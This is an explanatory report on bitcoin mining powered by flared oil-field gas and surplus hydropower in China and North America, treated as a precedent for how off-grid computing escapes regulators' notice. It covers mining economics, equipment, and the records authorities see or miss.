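# Bitcoin mining on flared gas and remote hydropower as a precedent for off-grid computing

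## Flared gas, surplus hydropower and bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners run specialized computers that compete to add entries to its public ledger, and the winners receive new coins. Electricity is the main running cost. From about 2013, some miners cut that cost by moving their computers to energy that had no other buyer, first at dams in southwest China and later at oil wells in North America, where companies were burning natural gas as waste. Crusoe, a Denver company that started out mining with this gas in 2018, sold its mining business in 2025 and now builds data centers for artificial intelligence.

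This history gives anyone who wants to regulate computing more than a decade of evidence on how easily operators can move computers to energy sources in places where authorities do not routinely look, though AI hardware may be harder to relocate than mining hardware was.

### Gas that nobody buys

Oil and natural gas often sit in the same rock, so a company that drills for oil also gets gas, called associated gas. The company can move the oil by truck, but gas takes up far more room for the same energy and needs a pipeline or costly equipment to compress or liquefy it. The gas is stranded if the nearest pipeline or buyer is too far away for the company to sell it at a profit.

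A pipeline makes sense when it can gather a lot of gas from wells close together, as the World Bank's *Gas Flaring Explained* points out, but many oil fields are small, scattered or erratic in output. Even near a pipeline, an operator may fail to get a right of way, or the system may have no spare capacity. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on associated gas, accepts either as evidence that a connection is infeasible. Reinjection, or pumping the gas back underground, needs suitable rock and an injection well.

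The operator can also burn the gas in a generator on site, but an oil well needs little power. Bernstein, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Action to Reduce Gas Flaring*, calculate that a moderate flare of 5 million cubic feet a day could supply up to 35 megawatts if a plant turned 55 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. Small engines are less efficient, but even half that output is far more than a few oil pumps use.

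The remaining option is to dispose of the gas, either by flaring it (burning it at the well) or by venting it (releasing it unburned). Venting is much worse for the climate because natural gas is mostly methane. Bernstein and colleagues put methane's warming effect at 82.5 times that of carbon dioxide, ton for ton, over twenty years.

Producers flared 167 billion cubic meters of gas worldwide in 2025, the most since 2019, and the World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) values that gas at $54 billion. The volume was 6 percent above a revised figure for 2024, according to EnergyNow's *Global gas flaring rises to highest level since 2019*. The World Bank's *Gas Flaring and Methane Overview* estimates that a year's flared gas could generate about 750 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. Bitcoin mining worldwide was using about a quarter of that, roughly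 190 terawatt-hours a year, in December 2025, according to a preliminary Cambridge estimate in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

Only some of that gas would suit a miner. Szabo (2026), in *Clarification of Regulatory Provisions Concerning Limits on Flaring Associated Gas*, a memorandum from EPA's air office, explains that wells with a pipeline also flare when the line is full, a downstream plant is down for maintenance, a well surges, or a glut pushes the gas price below zero, as often happens at the Waha trading hub in West Texas. EPA's rules let a connected well flare for up to 30 days per interruption. Gas that may be available only briefly is of little use to a miner who has to haul in a generator. The gas worth building for is flared day after day, a practice the industry calls routine flaring.

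It is unclear how much flaring is temporary. Companies that report to the World Bank attribute about 70 percent of their flaring to temporary faults, but they account for only 10 to 12 percent of the volume flared worldwide. Bernstein and colleagues also cite satellite data suggesting that much of this "temporary" flaring never really stops.

A new pipeline can end the opportunity. The United States cut flaring by 7 percent in 2025, and the World Bank gives much of the credit to the Matterhorn Express pipeline in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. By contrast, a 2024 federal rule gives producers a reason to host a generator. Oil wells begun since May 7, 2024 have been barred from routine flaring since May 7, 2026, and using the gas on site is one of the lawful alternatives. That reason may weaken, because EPA proposed on October 27, 2026 to accept flares that are 95 percent efficient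 instead, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Hydropower that nobody buys

Dams have a similar problem in the wet months. A dam with a full reservoir, or no reservoir, must either run its turbines or let the water past them. If local customers have enough power and the transmission lines out of the region are full, nobody can take the extra, which is called surplus hydropower.

Sichuan, in southwest China, produces more hydropower than any other province. It had almost 90 gigawatts of capacity in late 2021, nearly double what local users needed, according to Sixth Tone's *How the Lights Went Off in China's Hydropower Capital* (2022). Buyers elsewhere in China had contracts for much of the rest, but transmission lines lagged behind dam construction. In 2017 the province's producers held back a record 55 terawatt-hours they could not sell, about what the city of Wuhan uses in a year.

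A hydropower surplus can disappear. In Yunnan, which borders Sichuan, the grid company reported using 99.3 percent of the available hydropower in 2019, according to the Stimson Center's *Translation of CSG 2019 Lancang Report* (2020). In summer 2022, drought cut Sichuan's hydropower to less than half of local demand, and the government called on some 4,000 companies to reduce production.

Three years later, Sichuan had a surplus again. On September 20, 2025, the price in its trial spot market stayed below zero all day, according to Caixin's *Why Electricity Prices in China's Hydropower Heartland Turned Negative* (2025). Reservoirs were full after heavy rain, and dam operators generated power at a loss to avoid spilling water. According to the commentary, rigid contracts and coal plants that kept running despite the surplus also contributed.

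*Data Centers as Dispatchable Loads to Harness Stranded Power* (2016) defines stranded power as all generation offered to the grid that has no economic value, including power the grid accepts at a price of zero or less. The paper used wind power in the American Midwest as its example and proposed treating computing as a load that grid operators could switch on when such power was available. By 2016, bitcoin miners in China had been setting up beside dams for about three years.

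### How mining turns electricity into money

Bitcoin has no central authority to decide who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block, to the ledger. It uses a lottery called proof of work, in which machines use electricity to make guesses. *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (Cai, Sadali and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. A machine takes a draft of the next block, inserts an arbitrary number and runs the result through a fixed scrambling function, which produces an effectively random number between 0 and 2^256 − 1. If the output is below a target, the machine wins and its owner collects the reward. Otherwise, the machine tries another number. Each guess succeeds with probability target ÷ 2^256, regardless of earlier guesses. The network resets the target every 2,016 blocks to keep blocks about ten minutes apart however many machines join.

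Mining capacity is therefore a matter of guesses per second, the hash rate. Revenue and power bill both grow in proportion to it:

- expected revenue = hash rate × time × expected bitcoin per guess × bitcoin price
- electricity cost = hash rate × time × energy per guess × electricity price

Cai and colleagues estimate the returns on one mining machine at the prices of December 31, 2023. It runs on ASICs, chips built only for mining and of no use for AI, and makes 110 trillion guesses a second. Its expected revenue over a year is $2,963, and it would use $2,514 of electricity at 8.85 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving about $450 to cover all other costs, including the machine itself. At 4.5 cents, the median price among miners surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), the margin would be nearly four times as large. Electricity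 made up over 80 percent of those miners' operating expenses, according to CryptoRank's *Bitcoin mining pushes sustainability agenda*.

Margins have since shrunk. Miners track the "hashprice", which *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (CoinLab, 2026) describes as daily revenue for each thousand trillion guesses per second. The 2023 example implies a hashprice of about $74. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reported that it was below $20 on December 6, 2026. At $20, the same machine covers its electricity only if power costs less than about 2.8 cents. Newer machines can cover higher power prices, but low margins clearly push miners toward energy that nobody else wants.

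A single machine like the one above, mining alone, would win a block about once in 190 years. The whole network made nearly 1.1 × 10^21 guesses a second in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). That is ten million times the machine's rate. Mining pools combine many miners' work, collect the rewards and share them out by a published formula, less a fee. Cai and colleagues liken this to insurance. Pooling makes the income of a small mine beside one oil well fairly steady.

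### Why a mine can go almost anywhere

A bitcoin mine sends and receives so little data that a mobile-phone or satellite link can carry it. The mining pool sends each machine a short description of the block to work on, and the machine reports back only the rare guesses that come close to the target, as proof that it is working. An ordinary data center moves web pages, video and company files, so its builders look for sites with fiber-optic lines.

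A bitcoin mine also doesn't need to be near customers. The network pays for a valid block wherever it is mined, and a one-second delay in receiving each new block wastes roughly one six-hundredth of a machine's work. Companies that run websites or process payments often want their servers near users, who notice much shorter delays.

Power cuts do a mine no lasting harm, because each guess is independent of the last and a machine that shuts down loses only time. Operators can cut consumption within minutes, and miners in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey reported cutting 888 gigawatt-hours of demand in 2023. Ordinary data centers sell uninterrupted service, so their owners pay for batteries and backup generators. AI jobs vary in how well they tolerate interruptions. An idle mining ASIC still earns nothing while newer models make it obsolete, so intermittent power suits old,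 cheap machines better than new ones.

Miners can also move their equipment, because they pack it into modular data centers, container-sized units that hold the computers, cooling and electrical gear. Reuters' *Oil drillers and Bitcoin miners bond over natural gas* (2021) describes trailers with generators and computers backing up to well pads along the Rockies and Great Plains, some running on gas from a single well. Steve Degenfelder of Kirkwood Oil and Gas, a Wyoming producer, told Reuters that the best fit was stranded gas in volumes too low to justify a pipeline. When the gas runs down or a pipeline arrives, a truck can take the container to another well. A conventional data center can't be moved this way because it is a building with its own substation and cooling plant.

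### What authorities ordinarily see

Governments learn of large power users in several ordinary ways, and the most dependable is the grid connection. A company that wants tens of megawatts must apply to the utility, which studies the request, installs a meter and sends a bill. A bitcoin miner that runs a container of computers from a generator on an oil pad bypasses this whole process.

A plant license is harder to avoid, at least on paper. Where the law requires permission to run a power plant, the requirement may cover a plant that supplies only its owner's computers, even if it is off the grid. In practice, the regulator may learn of the plant only if the owner applies or somebody complains.

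Air permits depend on an engine's exhaust emissions, so they also apply off the grid. A small engine may still fall below the threshold for an individual permit or qualify for a general one.

Land-use approval is a weaker check on computing at an oil well than elsewhere. A new data center on farmland typically needs a zoning decision, often with a public hearing. An oil pad is already in industrial use, and the computers arrive by truck in a container. Local rules may still require a permit, but there are no months of construction to draw an inspector's attention.

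The oil company, which may not be the miner, must still report flaring. In the United States, regulators know about the well pad before any mining container arrives, because EPA requires companies to give notice before they complete a hydraulically fractured well. A company that uses the 30-day exception must also record the reason for each flaring incident and when it started and ended, and include the incidents in an annual report. Once the gas goes to a generator, however, it no longer counts as flared, and the company need not mention computers when it reports fuel used on site.

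Satellites have the same limitation. Bernstein and colleagues call flaring highly visible and easy to measure from space, but an engine has no open flame for satellites to detect, and their images can't show whether a flare shrank because of a generator or a pipeline. Company reports also have gaps. BBC journalists found hundreds of oil fields whose operators did not declare flaring emissions, according to Offshore Technology.

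Official surveys are the most likely to miss a mine, because a statistical agency usually sends questionnaires only to the utilities, registered plants and known companies on its lists. Academic estimates have had a similar gap. Ibañez and Freier (2023) note in *Can Bitcoin Stop Climate Change?* that a widely used Cambridge index relied on the internet addresses of mining pools and the local grid's energy mix. It therefore overlooked renewable mining "behind the meter", where on-site generation supplies the power, whether or not the site also has a grid connection.

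### Off-grid, unlicensed and hidden

An off-grid mine can be known to the authorities, even though most of the duties that still apply on an oil pad depend on somebody filing a form. An "off-grid" site has no connection to the public electricity network. An "unlicensed" site is one whose operator lacks a permission that the law requires, so a site whose generator is too small to need a license does not count. A "hidden" site is one the responsible authorities do not know about, either because the owner conceals it or because nobody has looked.

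Crusoe ran its early off-grid business openly. In October 2021 it had 44 data centers in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and Colorado, according to Argus Media's *Bitcoin miners help US oil producers cut flaring* (2021), and its customers included well-known oil companies. North Dakota offered a tax credit for such systems. Jim Wright, one of the three commissioners who regulate oil and gas in Texas, was telling producers with unwanted gas to contact outside firms, including crypto miners.

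A bitcoin mine inside a factory may go unnoticed even though it has a meter and a monthly bill, because it runs on the factory's existing account and the utility thinks it is supplying a factory. An unlicensed power plant can run for months within earshot of its neighbors. Enforcement records include only the unlicensed plants that somebody found, so they don't show how many went undetected.

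## Mines beside dams in southwest China, 2013 to 2020

The first large Chinese bitcoin mines ran on coal power in Shanxi and Inner Mongolia. Miners started moving to the mountains of the southwest around 2014, when they found hydropower stations there that were failing for lack of customers.

In *My Life Inside a Remote Chinese Bitcoin Mine*, Mu, who was marketing chief at the bitcoin company HaoBTC, describes one of these stations. HaoBTC's chief executive, Wu Gang, came across the private 25-megawatt station in the Tibetan part of Sichuan. It had begun generating in 2013 and was already struggling to pay its staff. It couldn't get a quota to sell to the national grid, which preferred state-owned stations, and the county grid could take only a small share of its output. Wu brought in machines from two existing mines, and by 2015 more than 10,000 were running beside the station, with seven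 people to look after them. The station's managers had no idea what bitcoin was, according to the magazine *That's*, but local officials were pleased with the money and jobs.

### Stations with power to spare

Many other stations were in the same position. Yunnan's dams spilled enough water to generate 24 terawatt-hours in the first nine months of 2017, according to Guizhou Energy Bureau's *前三季度重点地区及主要河流（河段）水电利用统计表*, an official table of hydropower use. The table's figure for Sichuan, 12.4 terawatt-hours, covers only the water that stations spilled when they cut output to follow daily demand. Stations on just one river in western Sichuan, the Dadu, lost 16 terawatt-hours, a third of what they could have generated.

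In January 2019 Sichuan's government announced that it would stop all new small hydropower projects, according to JEPIC's *四川省、今後、小規模水力発電所の開発を全面的に禁止する方針* (2019), a notice from Japan's electric power information center. By then the province had another 28.4 gigawatts of hydropower under construction.

A mine could use a station's surplus power without waiting for a new transmission line. ChinaFile's *Inside the World of Chinese Bitcoin 'Mining'* describes a September 2016 visit to Ngawa, a mountainous prefecture in Sichuan also called Aba, where station owners either sold their surplus to miners or set up mines themselves. One investor had persuaded a station owner to build a mine next door, and it held 550 machines. Another operator looked after more than 7,000 machines for clients across China, who checked their earnings on a phone app and did not have to visit.

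Local governments often offered miners power for pennies or for free, TIME reported, because a mine brought jobs and raised local output figures on paper. The mines grew as a result. Caixin's *The Fall of China’s Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes one in Ngawa's Heishui county that held 80,000 machines at its peak and bought power from a state-owned station. Its owner, who had more than ten mines in Sichuan, was a regular guest at government events, where officials praised the business as a model energy consumer that had helped lift local people out of poverty.

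### What the stations could legally sell

Bitcoin mining was legal in China during these years, but buying power directly from a power station was not, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. Miners had to buy Sichuan's hydropower through the grid, which cost more than a direct connection but less than power elsewhere in the country. Many ignored the rule and built beside the stations. In the rainy season, local prices fell as low as one US cent per kilowatt-hour.

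These mines were unlicensed, but a warehouse full of loud fans next to a dam was obvious to anyone in the county, and county officials were often glad to have it. Officials further away may have known much less. The miners who spoke to ChinaFile asked it not to name their villages, and TIME found companies with offices in Shenzhen and Shanghai that claimed to work on artificial intelligence or big data but earned their money from mines at distant dams.

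The grid company had less power over the stations than its size suggests. In November 2017, the State Grid branch in Danba, a county on the Dadu, sent local stations a notice telling them to stop supplying bitcoin miners because mining was illegal. Xu and Zhou (2017) reported in *Power Firm 'Misworded' Document on Supplying Bitcoin Mines, Mining Not Banned* that electricity regulators said there was no such ban and the company called its own notice "misworded". According to Zhao (2017), the branch conceded that a state-owned company had no authority to rule on whether mining was legitimate. It then complained only that some small stations might have broken agreements to supply local residents before businesses such as mines.

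The grid company could enforce those agreements, and it could buy less power from stations whose owners displeased it. Neither threat would have worried the owners of a station like the one HaoBTC found, which sold the grid very little. Jiang Zhuoer, founder of the mining pool BTC.TOP, told Zhao that the dispute was really about who profited from the stations. That seems right, since a station that sold directly to a mine bypassed the grid company.

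Sichuan's government wanted to end direct supply without losing the customers. In July 2019 it decided to set up demonstration zones where energy-intensive industries could use hydropower that would otherwise go to waste in summer and autumn. The six "model zones" were all in remote areas, according to South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown*. A company in a zone got a site near the hydropower stations and a preferential price. In return, it paid taxes and took its power through the grid.

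The zone documents named blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin, as a key industry and didn't mention mining, but in practice the zones let miners in. Liangshan prefecture attracted five "big data" projects that turned out to be mines, according to the blockchain blogger Colin Wu, and Ganzi prefecture's list of accepted companies in April 2020 included two mining projects. CoinDesk (2020) reported that the city of Ya'an publicly invited blockchain firms to use its surplus power that month. The city also asked those drawing power illegally from stations to apply for a proper grid supply. One Chinese lawyer interpreted this as an offer to admit any mine that corrected the mistake.

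Miners never had secure permission to operate. In May 2020 Sichuan's finance authority asked the prefectures to withdraw from mining, but a month later several mines won places in the zones. Sichuan's grid operator expected the industry's power consumption to double within a year as compliant mines moved in. Yunnan, where miners had also bought power directly from stations, was slower to follow. Its government did not announce a "blockchain computing" plan until 2021. The Block's *Chinese hydropower hub reveals 'blockchain computing' plan* (2021) described the plan as a possible first step toward similar zones.

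Once a mine joined a zone, the grid company could ration its power. On May 16, 2021, when hot weather had raised demand and the rains were late, State Grid ordered companies in Ngawa's zone to cut their power use, according to The Block's *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap* (2021). The miners and the other companies complied.

### The yearly move between dams and coal

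The rains in Sichuan start in May, peak from June to September and fade in October. After that, hydropower stations had less water and charged far more. Some miners then trucked their machines to Inner Mongolia or Xinjiang, where coal plants supplied cheap power all winter, and brought them back the next spring. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, treated the dry season as a regular event in its advice to customers. In an interview for *China's pledge to crack down on mining* (Tully, 2021), Alex de Vries, an economist who tracks bitcoin's energy use, described a cycle of four months on hydropower and eight on coal, with journeys of up to 3,000 miles.

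Yicai Global's *The Year I Worked as a Bitcoin Miner*, a former worker's memoir, follows one mine through the cycle in 2017. The mine had more than 20,000 machines and drew 40 megawatts. In Ordos, Inner Mongolia, its power cost over 100 million yuan a year, which works out at about 0.29 yuan (4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. In spring the owner moved everything to sheds beside a dam in Kangding, Sichuan, and bought the hydropower station's entire output for 4 to 5 million yuan a month. If the mine still drew 40 megawatts, it was paying about half the Ordos price per kilowatt-hour.

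The worker doesn't say how much the trucks or the lost mining time cost, but moving the machines there and back made financial sense only if it cost less than the owner saved on power. Over four months, that saving comes to around 15 million yuan, or 750 yuan ($110) per machine.

Suppose the machines stood idle for a week each way, and electricity made up about 65 percent of the mine's costs, in line with ChinaFile's report on Ngawa. If revenue barely covered costs, the idle weeks would have cost 2 or 3 million yuan, leaving most of the saving for transport and breakages. If revenue was three times costs, as it might be in a boom, the idle weeks alone would have used up the saving. Migration therefore made most sense when margins were thin. Lost weeks were also hard to make up, because a mining machine was obsolete within about 18 months, by de Vries's estimate.

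Miners who moved were still subject to the decisions of local officials. At the end of 2017, the same owner chose Xinjiang for the winter. Just after New Year, the authorities there asked to inspect the mine and withdrew its electricity discount, raising the price from 0.2–0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the standard 0.4. The machines were still making money, but the owner closed the business because of growing political risk.

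### How Cambridge located the machines

Evidence for the migration was mostly anecdotal until mining pools shared data on their members' locations. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a university research group, used the data to map bitcoin mining monthly from September 2019. Rauchs (2021) presented the results in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1 percent at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 percent to a low of 9.6 percent.

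Most of Xinjiang's machines must have left or shut down, because new machines in Sichuan could not have caused that change by themselves. If Xinjiang's machines had kept running, Chinese mining as a whole would have had to grow almost sixfold in a few months for Xinjiang's share to fall so far. The figures track computing power by place, not individual machines, so it is impossible to tell from them how many machines left and how many shut down.

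China's share of world mining fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. Over the same period, the United States' share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 percent and Kazakhstan's from 1.4 to 8.2 percent. Russia had 6.8 percent and Iran 4.6 percent in April 2021.

The mining pools BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry supplied the data. Rauchs puts their combined share of the network at about 37 percent. For the 2020 wet season, the table in CCAF's *Methodology* lists only three pools, with 32 percent of the network.

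The method estimates where mines are from their internet connections to mining pools. A pool can look up the approximate location of a mine's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. Each pool adds up its members' hash rate by country, and in some cases by province, and sends Cambridge only the totals. The researchers combine these totals and assume that the rest of the network has the same geographic distribution. Where a pool gives no provincial breakdown, they fill it in from the pools that do.

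Most of the sample came from pools that once had their headquarters in China, which could inflate China's share. CCAF argues that low fees also drew many foreign miners to these pools. This possible bias matters less for the comparison between Sichuan and Xinjiang, unless miners in the two provinces favored different pools.

Miners can also disguise their internet addresses with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server elsewhere. One pool's records showed so much mining in Zhejiang, a coastal province, that the Cambridge team reassigned Zhejiang's share to the other provinces in proportion to their existing shares. Germany and Ireland also kept showing large shares, although the team knew of no significant mining in either country.

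Hiding a mine's location with a VPN costs the miner little. CCAF argues that VPNs are normally a modest problem because the extra delay costs miners money, but a relay that delayed news of each block by a fifth of a second would waste only about one three-thousandth of a mine's work. A miner buying illegal power from a dam might accept that loss to avoid being located. Sichuan's true share could therefore have been higher or lower than the pools' records suggest, but year-round VPN use would not produce a swing that followed the rains.

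The Cambridge figures cast doubt on a common claim of the time, that Sichuan alone held more than half of the world's mining. Even if China still had its September 2019 share of the world's mining, 61.1 percent of that share would be 46 percent of the world total.

*Spatial analysis of global Bitcoin mining* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measured how tightly miners clustered, using data from June 2018 to May 2019, mainly from BTC.com. The researchers divided the Earth's surface into 7,205 hexagonal cells and found mining in 933 of them, across 139 countries, but 18 cells held 61.8 percent of the computing power. Their sample leaned toward large and medium-sized miners, so the true distribution was probably somewhat more even.

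### The Xinjiang coal-mine flood

A coal mine flood in Xinjiang in April 2021, near the end of the dry season, let researchers check this concentration without relying on IP addresses. The mine, in Hutubi county, flooded on April 10, trapping 21 people. The local government announced safety inspections on April 15, several power plants shut down, and bitcoin's hash rate began to drop the next day.

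Scharnowski and Shi (2026), in *Bitcoin blackout*, measured the fall from the public ledger. Nobody can observe the network's hash rate directly, but the time between blocks reveals it:

- estimated hash rate = 2^32 × difficulty ÷ average seconds between blocks

The difficulty of finding a block didn't change during the blackout, so longer gaps between blocks meant that fewer machines were working. Estimated from these gaps, the hash rate averaged about 170 × 10^18 guesses a second before the blackout and 130 × 10^18 during it, a drop of 24 percent. At the efficiency of machines then in use, the missing capacity would have drawn about 2,000 megawatts, as much as a large coal plant can supply.

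Other estimates ranged from 16 percent, in The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate set to regain loss* (2021), to de Vries's 35 percent. Much of the spread is probably due to chance. The network normally produces about 144 blocks a day at random intervals, and this randomness alone typically moves a one-day estimate by 8 percent. Scharnowski and Shi averaged over a week, which cuts that error by more than half. Their figure also closely matches Xinjiang's share of world mining at the time, which was about 25 percent on the Cambridge map.

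In *How much Bitcoin comes from dirty coal?* (Tully, 2021), de Vries concluded more strongly that nearly all of Xinjiang's Bitcoin mining was in Hutubi and three neighboring counties and ran on power from the flooded coal mine. Scharnowski and Shi also infer that the Bitcoin mines were close together, but the size of the drop can't establish that. According to The Block, the government had ordered inspections at coal-fired power stations after accidents in three provinces, and power in Xinjiang came back region by region as inspectors finished. Bitcoin mines scattered across Xinjiang would also have lost power if one order covered all their power plants. Either way, a decision about coal safety in a single region shut down about a quarter of the Bitcoin network, which had miners in well over a hundred countries.

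Bitcoin kept working, but more slowly. According to de Vries's figures, the cost of sending a payment rose from about $16 to $52 over the weekend as users bid for space in fewer blocks. A lower hash rate also makes the ledger cheaper to attack in principle, though Stinner and Tyrell (2022) show in a model that a simultaneous change in bitcoin's price can offset this.

Power began to return on April 22. By May 2, mining equipment from Xinjiang was arriving in Heishui county for the rainy season. Seven weeks later, China's national crackdown closed the 80,000-machine mine there.

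## Mining on oil-field gas, 2016 to 2021: equipment and costs

Steve Barbour, an engineer who had worked since 2011 in the heavy-oil fields around Lloydminster, on the border of Alberta and Saskatchewan in western Canada, was looking for a use for waste gas. He began reading about bitcoin in 2016, could find nobody mining it at oil wells, and founded Upstream Data in January 2017.

Heavy oil there comes up full of sand, which rules out pipelines, as Barbour explains in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 035*, a 2021 interview. Producers truck the oil away, and most sites have no gas line either. Alberta let each site vent up to 500 cubic meters of gas a day, about 18 Mcf. (An Mcf is 1,000 cubic feet and holds about one million British thermal units, or Btu, of energy.) Upstream's smallest generator used a Chevrolet V8 truck engine, which burned 400 to 500 cubic meters a day to make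 50 kilowatts. One engine could therefore burn all the gas a small well was allowed to vent.

Sales were slow at first. Adam Ortolf, who runs Upstream's US business development, told NBC Connecticut that people laughed him out of the room in 2018. By July 2019 the company had built only four of its skids, portable units that hold the mining computers, according to American Gas' *Here's what you can do with that extra gas*. The fourth went to a team in Texas that had drilled for oil and found only gas. By 2022 Upstream was working with 140 mines across North America.

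Others copied the idea easily. Brent Whitehead and Matt Lohstroh, students at Texas A&M, came across a similar Canadian operation on Twitter, according to Texas A&M University's *How two former students started mining bitcoin fueled by flared natural gas* (2022). In 2019 they spent their savings from lawn care and landscaping on one of Barbour's containers, although he warned them it was still being field-tested. Their company, Giga, started with 35 machines on a Texas well. Some of its early customers were small producers who were flaring illegally or couldn't get a permit. Giga's revenue passed $4 million in 2021.

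Crusoe had far more money. Chase Lochmiller, who came from computing, and Cully Cavness, who came from oil and gas, invested $600,000 with their founding team in late 2018. By early 2021 the company had raised or arranged to borrow about $238 million.

### From the well to the network

At the well, a tank called a separator lets the gas rise off the oil and water, and a second vessel, the scrubber, catches the remaining droplets. In *A New Technology For Flare Mitigation*, a March 2021 presentation to North Dakota legislators, Cavness places Crusoe's connection just downstream of the scrubber. The oil company fits a valve there, usually on the pipe that leads to the flare.

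Gas from an oil well is often "rich", meaning that it contains propane and heavier compounds as well as methane. Many engines run badly on it. Cavness told Midstream Business that Crusoe chose generators that could burn rich gas without processing, so most sites needed no treatment plant. The gas still had to meet limits, which Crusoe's *A New Technology For Flare Mitigation* listed in October 2021 as a heat content of 900 to 2,500 Btu per cubic foot, a pressure of 30 to 150 pounds per square inch, and less than 20 parts per million of hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous and corrodes engines. Upstream's small engines need only about five ounces per square inch of pressure, according to Upstream Data's *How we set up a stranded gas well for bitcoin mining*, so they can run on the weak flow from an old well.

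Customers waited several weeks to several months for the equipment. Crusoe then installed it in four to nine days: one or two for the valve, one for the generator, one to five for the container of computers and one for the start-up. A package that used 300 Mcf of gas a day fitted on a plot of 50 by 75 feet.

Each container holds a wall of ASICs and the fans that cool them. At most sites Crusoe linked the containers to the internet by satellite. The delay of about 600 milliseconds was too short to matter for mining. Crusoe also used microwave links and fiber-optic cable, which cut the delay to about 10 milliseconds and suited other kinds of computing better.

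The flare stays in place as a backup to burn the gas when the generator stops, along with any gas the engines can't use. Dietrich's *Bitcoin fracking turns waste gas to digital gold in Bakken oil field* describes a pad near Sidney, Montana, where the wells produced 1.5 million cubic feet of gas a day in June 2021. Crusoe's four generators used 1.2 million of that, and the rest went to the flare.

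### Who owned the gas and who got paid

Crusoe bought the gas from the oil company, took ownership at a "delivery point" on the well pad, and supplied and ran everything beyond it. The oil company paid little or nothing. Across the industry, Reuters found that some oil companies gave their gas away, others sold it, and a few took payment in bitcoin.

Upstream mostly sold its equipment to oil companies, which kept the gas and the bitcoin, but it also placed some skids at its own expense and kept what they earned. EZ Blockchain, a Chicago company, supplied machines and services to Kirkwood Oil and Gas for a fee, and Kirkwood kept all the bitcoin. An oil company can also sell a miner electricity instead of gas, or share ownership of the mine, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *Bitcoins Energy Frontier Reshaping Markets and Legal Landscapes*. *Calgary company eyes power generation for bitcoin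 mining* (Graney, 2026) describes a more recent variation, in which New West Data of Calgary buys the wells themselves.

These arrangements leave different records. Whoever owns the mineral rights usually receives a royalty, a share of the value of what the well produces. If a miner buys the gas, the contract price normally determines the royalty, according to Hart Energy. If the oil company mines bitcoin itself, nobody sells any gas, and the company may argue that its lease allows it to use gas on site without paying a royalty. Outsiders then have fewer records to examine. Barbour said some of Upstream's smaller customers kept their bitcoin, and that part of the attraction was that nobody knew they had it.

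Royalty owners, unlike most regulators, have a direct financial reason to find out where the gas went. In a Colorado lawsuit, Hobe Minerals alleges that drillers paid a miner to take their gas, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Oil and Gas Addendum*. Hobe also argues that mining didn't count as production that keeps an oil and gas lease in force, according to Reed Smith's *Opportunities and considerations for gas-to-crypto projects*.

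The law firm Houston Harbaugh also says a federal report from early 2023 found that drillers had failed to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in royalties because of crypto mining. That figure seems far too high. Crusoe, one of the largest companies in the business, had kept nearly 22 billion cubic feet of gas out of flares by March 2025. At $3 per Mcf, that gas would have been worth about $66 million, and a one-eighth royalty on all of it would have been about $8 million.

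The owner of the land may have a claim too. Crusoe's *A New Technology for Flare Mitigation* (January 2021) told North Dakota legislators that its systems worked under the oil company's existing agreement with the landowner and didn't usually need further approval. But Bankes (2026) discusses an Alberta lease that covered only what was necessary to find and produce oil and gas, which excluded a bitcoin mine.

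Oil companies liked the flexibility of these deals. A shale well's output usually falls steeply in its first few years, but a pipeline company may still demand a minimum volume. Crusoe required no guaranteed volume and added or removed containers as the flow changed. A pad that began with 900 Mcf a day could supply three of Crusoe's packages, and when the flow fell to 600, Crusoe could truck one to another well.

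In January 2021 Crusoe was offering to take as little as 70 Mcf of gas a day, but by October it had raised its minimum to 300 Mcf. That left the smallest wells to companies like Upstream, whose engines each used about 15 Mcf a day. A miner would need about 20 of those engines to use 300 Mcf a day.

### What 300 Mcf a day can earn

A flow of 300 Mcf a day carries about 300 million Btu. A fairly efficient generator needs 10,000 Btu to make a kilowatt-hour:

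- electricity = 300,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30,000 kilowatt-hours a day
- power = 30,000 ÷ 24 = 1,250 kilowatts, or 1.25 megawatts

Upstream's truck engines would get only 0.8 to 1 megawatt from the same gas.

Suppose the mining machines use 20 joules per terahash (a trillion guesses). A watt is one joule per second, so 1.25 million watts can support 62,500 terahashes per second, or 62.5 petahashes per second. This ignores the power that the fans use.

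The hashprice, the daily revenue per petahash per second, was $19.04 on December 6, 2026, according to Belov. At that rate the mine would take in $1,190 a day, or about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and $4 per Mcf of gas. A miner who bought the same electricity from the grid at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay $1,500 a day and lose $310 before any other expense.

Electricity from free gas still costs money because somebody has to buy and maintain the generator. If the generator costs $1 million and lasts ten years, that is $274 a day, excluding interest. Maintenance at 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $450 a day. On these assumptions, the electricity costs $724 a day, or 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves the mine $466 a day for machines, staff and all other expenses.

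Revenue changes quickly. *Hashrate Index Roundup (August 17, 2026)* (Farahani, 2026) reported a hashprice of about $32 in mid-August, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) reported that it was still about $33 in early November. The hashprice then fell by more than 40 percent in five weeks.

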